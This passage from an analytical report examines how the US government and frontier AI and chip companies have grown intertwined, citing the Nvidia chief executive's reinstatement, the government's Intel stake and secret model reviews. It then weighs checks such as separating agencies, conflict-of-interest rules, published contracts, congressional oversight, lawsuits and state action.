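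Officials move to companies as well. In 2025 Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the administration, according to a Semafor report discussed in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*. Kelly had led the federal testing body now called CAISI. Former officials can bring a sense of public duty to a company, but officials who hope for such jobs may go easy on a future employer.

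### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia is the dominant supplier of chips to frontier developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. Huang disputes that suspicion. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 23 November, less than two weeks later, that its board had voted unanimously to bring him back.

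Trump said he had "convinced" the directors. Asked whether the fall in Nvidia's share price had influenced him, he answered "Probably so", but said the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang.

It is hard to know how much difference Trump made. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the board had ruled out Huang's return only days before, which supports Trump's version. But the directors may have needed little persuading. They had also watched the shares collapse, and the price rose by more than 30% when they changed their minds.

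The board's explanation is more worrying than the phone call. The board said "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that Huang posed no national security risk. The government was therefore vouching for Huang while it was still investigating Nvidia's business practices and the alleged intelligence operation, and while the president worried about the share price. The security assessment may have been correct, but Nvidia did not name the officials or describe their evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether economic concerns had influenced the assessment.

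Trump has since talked about taking a government stake in Nvidia too. Primack cites a report that senior White House officials want people to take the idea seriously.

### Did regulation cause this?

Frontier safety laws did not produce these ties. Congress has not passed such a law, and California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, after Stargate, the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic and the Intel deal. The government got its Intel shares by withholding subsidies. In Newcomer's *Ben Smith on Trump, Anthropic & the Collision of Government*, the journalist Ben Smith describes a "blending of public and private" and a belief that the government "should be involved in deals", a belief that has little to do with AI safety.

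Some safety campaigners think deregulation strengthened the ties between government and the AI industry. In Common Dreams (2026), Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI calls the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws an "industry giveaway" because it threatened states without offering federal safeguards to replace their laws. Parikh's group campaigns for such safeguards, but the order did use federal power to remove a restraint on companies.

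The evidence shows that fusion can grow without safety regulation, but regulation might also add to it, most likely through secret reviews. In July 2026 Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release, but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He later called the government's voluntary review of the Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Officials may have found serious flaws and had them fixed, or they may have asked for features useful to the military. The public can't tell which from Altman's statements. A law that made these reviews compulsory but kept them secret would lead to more such private talks, while requiring officials to publish their reasons would make the reviews easier to challenge.

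The choice of department matters too. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models. The Commerce Department also runs CAISI, controls exports and negotiated the Intel stake. If the department acquired shares in a frontier developer, the same Secretary would have to protect both the investment and the public.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress addressed that conflict by splitting up the agency and giving the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI law could likewise keep safety decisions away from any department that buys models or owns shares in developers. The separation would be incomplete, because the president may still control both sides.

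### Keeping someone outside the bloc

Conflict-of-interest rules work best against private gain. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but they can get waivers, and the law does not bind the president. Congress could make waivers harder to get and require departing officials to wait before joining a company they had overseen. These rules would not affect the government's stake in Intel, because no official personally owns the shares. They also would not restrain a politician who wants a booming stock market before an election.

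Publishing government contracts with AI companies would expose a different kind of tie. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI's and Google's military deals contain the limits the companies claim, and congressional committees could read the classified parts. But publication only informs people, and someone would still have to be willing and able to act on the information.

Congress has the power to act and has recently shown some willingness to use it. Primack reports that Senator Tim Scott threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for backing out of a hearing, and Lutnick then agreed to appear. Scott is a Republican, like the president, so his threat is better evidence of independence than a Democrat's criticism would be. But legislators of both parties want America to stay ahead of China, and many want new data centres in their districts, so they may share the bloc's aims even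 while they question its members.

Courts can help even when only one person objects. The Intel papers became public because a shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's board and the Commerce Department. That took about fifteen months, and the full board meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request. A judge will hear the case on 10 December (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Paisner could sue because he owned shares, but someone endangered by a model that both its developer and the government want to release may have no similar claim until the harm occurs.

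The states are more independent of the federal bloc. California sued OpenAI within two months of the White House accord. California does have some stake in the companies' success, since it collects income tax when AI workers sell their shares, but its attorney general does not owe his job to the president or the companies.

A formal check fails when no one entitled to use it wants to. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier could report that the grid model was dangerous, and a Secretary who wanted the model for the military could decide not to suspend it. The developer would have no reason to appeal, and the model would go on sale without anyone having broken the law.

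Congress could make this harder by requiring, rather than just allowing, the Secretary to suspend a model after such a report. A Secretary who refused would have to publish reasons and defend them in court if someone outside the bloc, such as the electricity company, sued.
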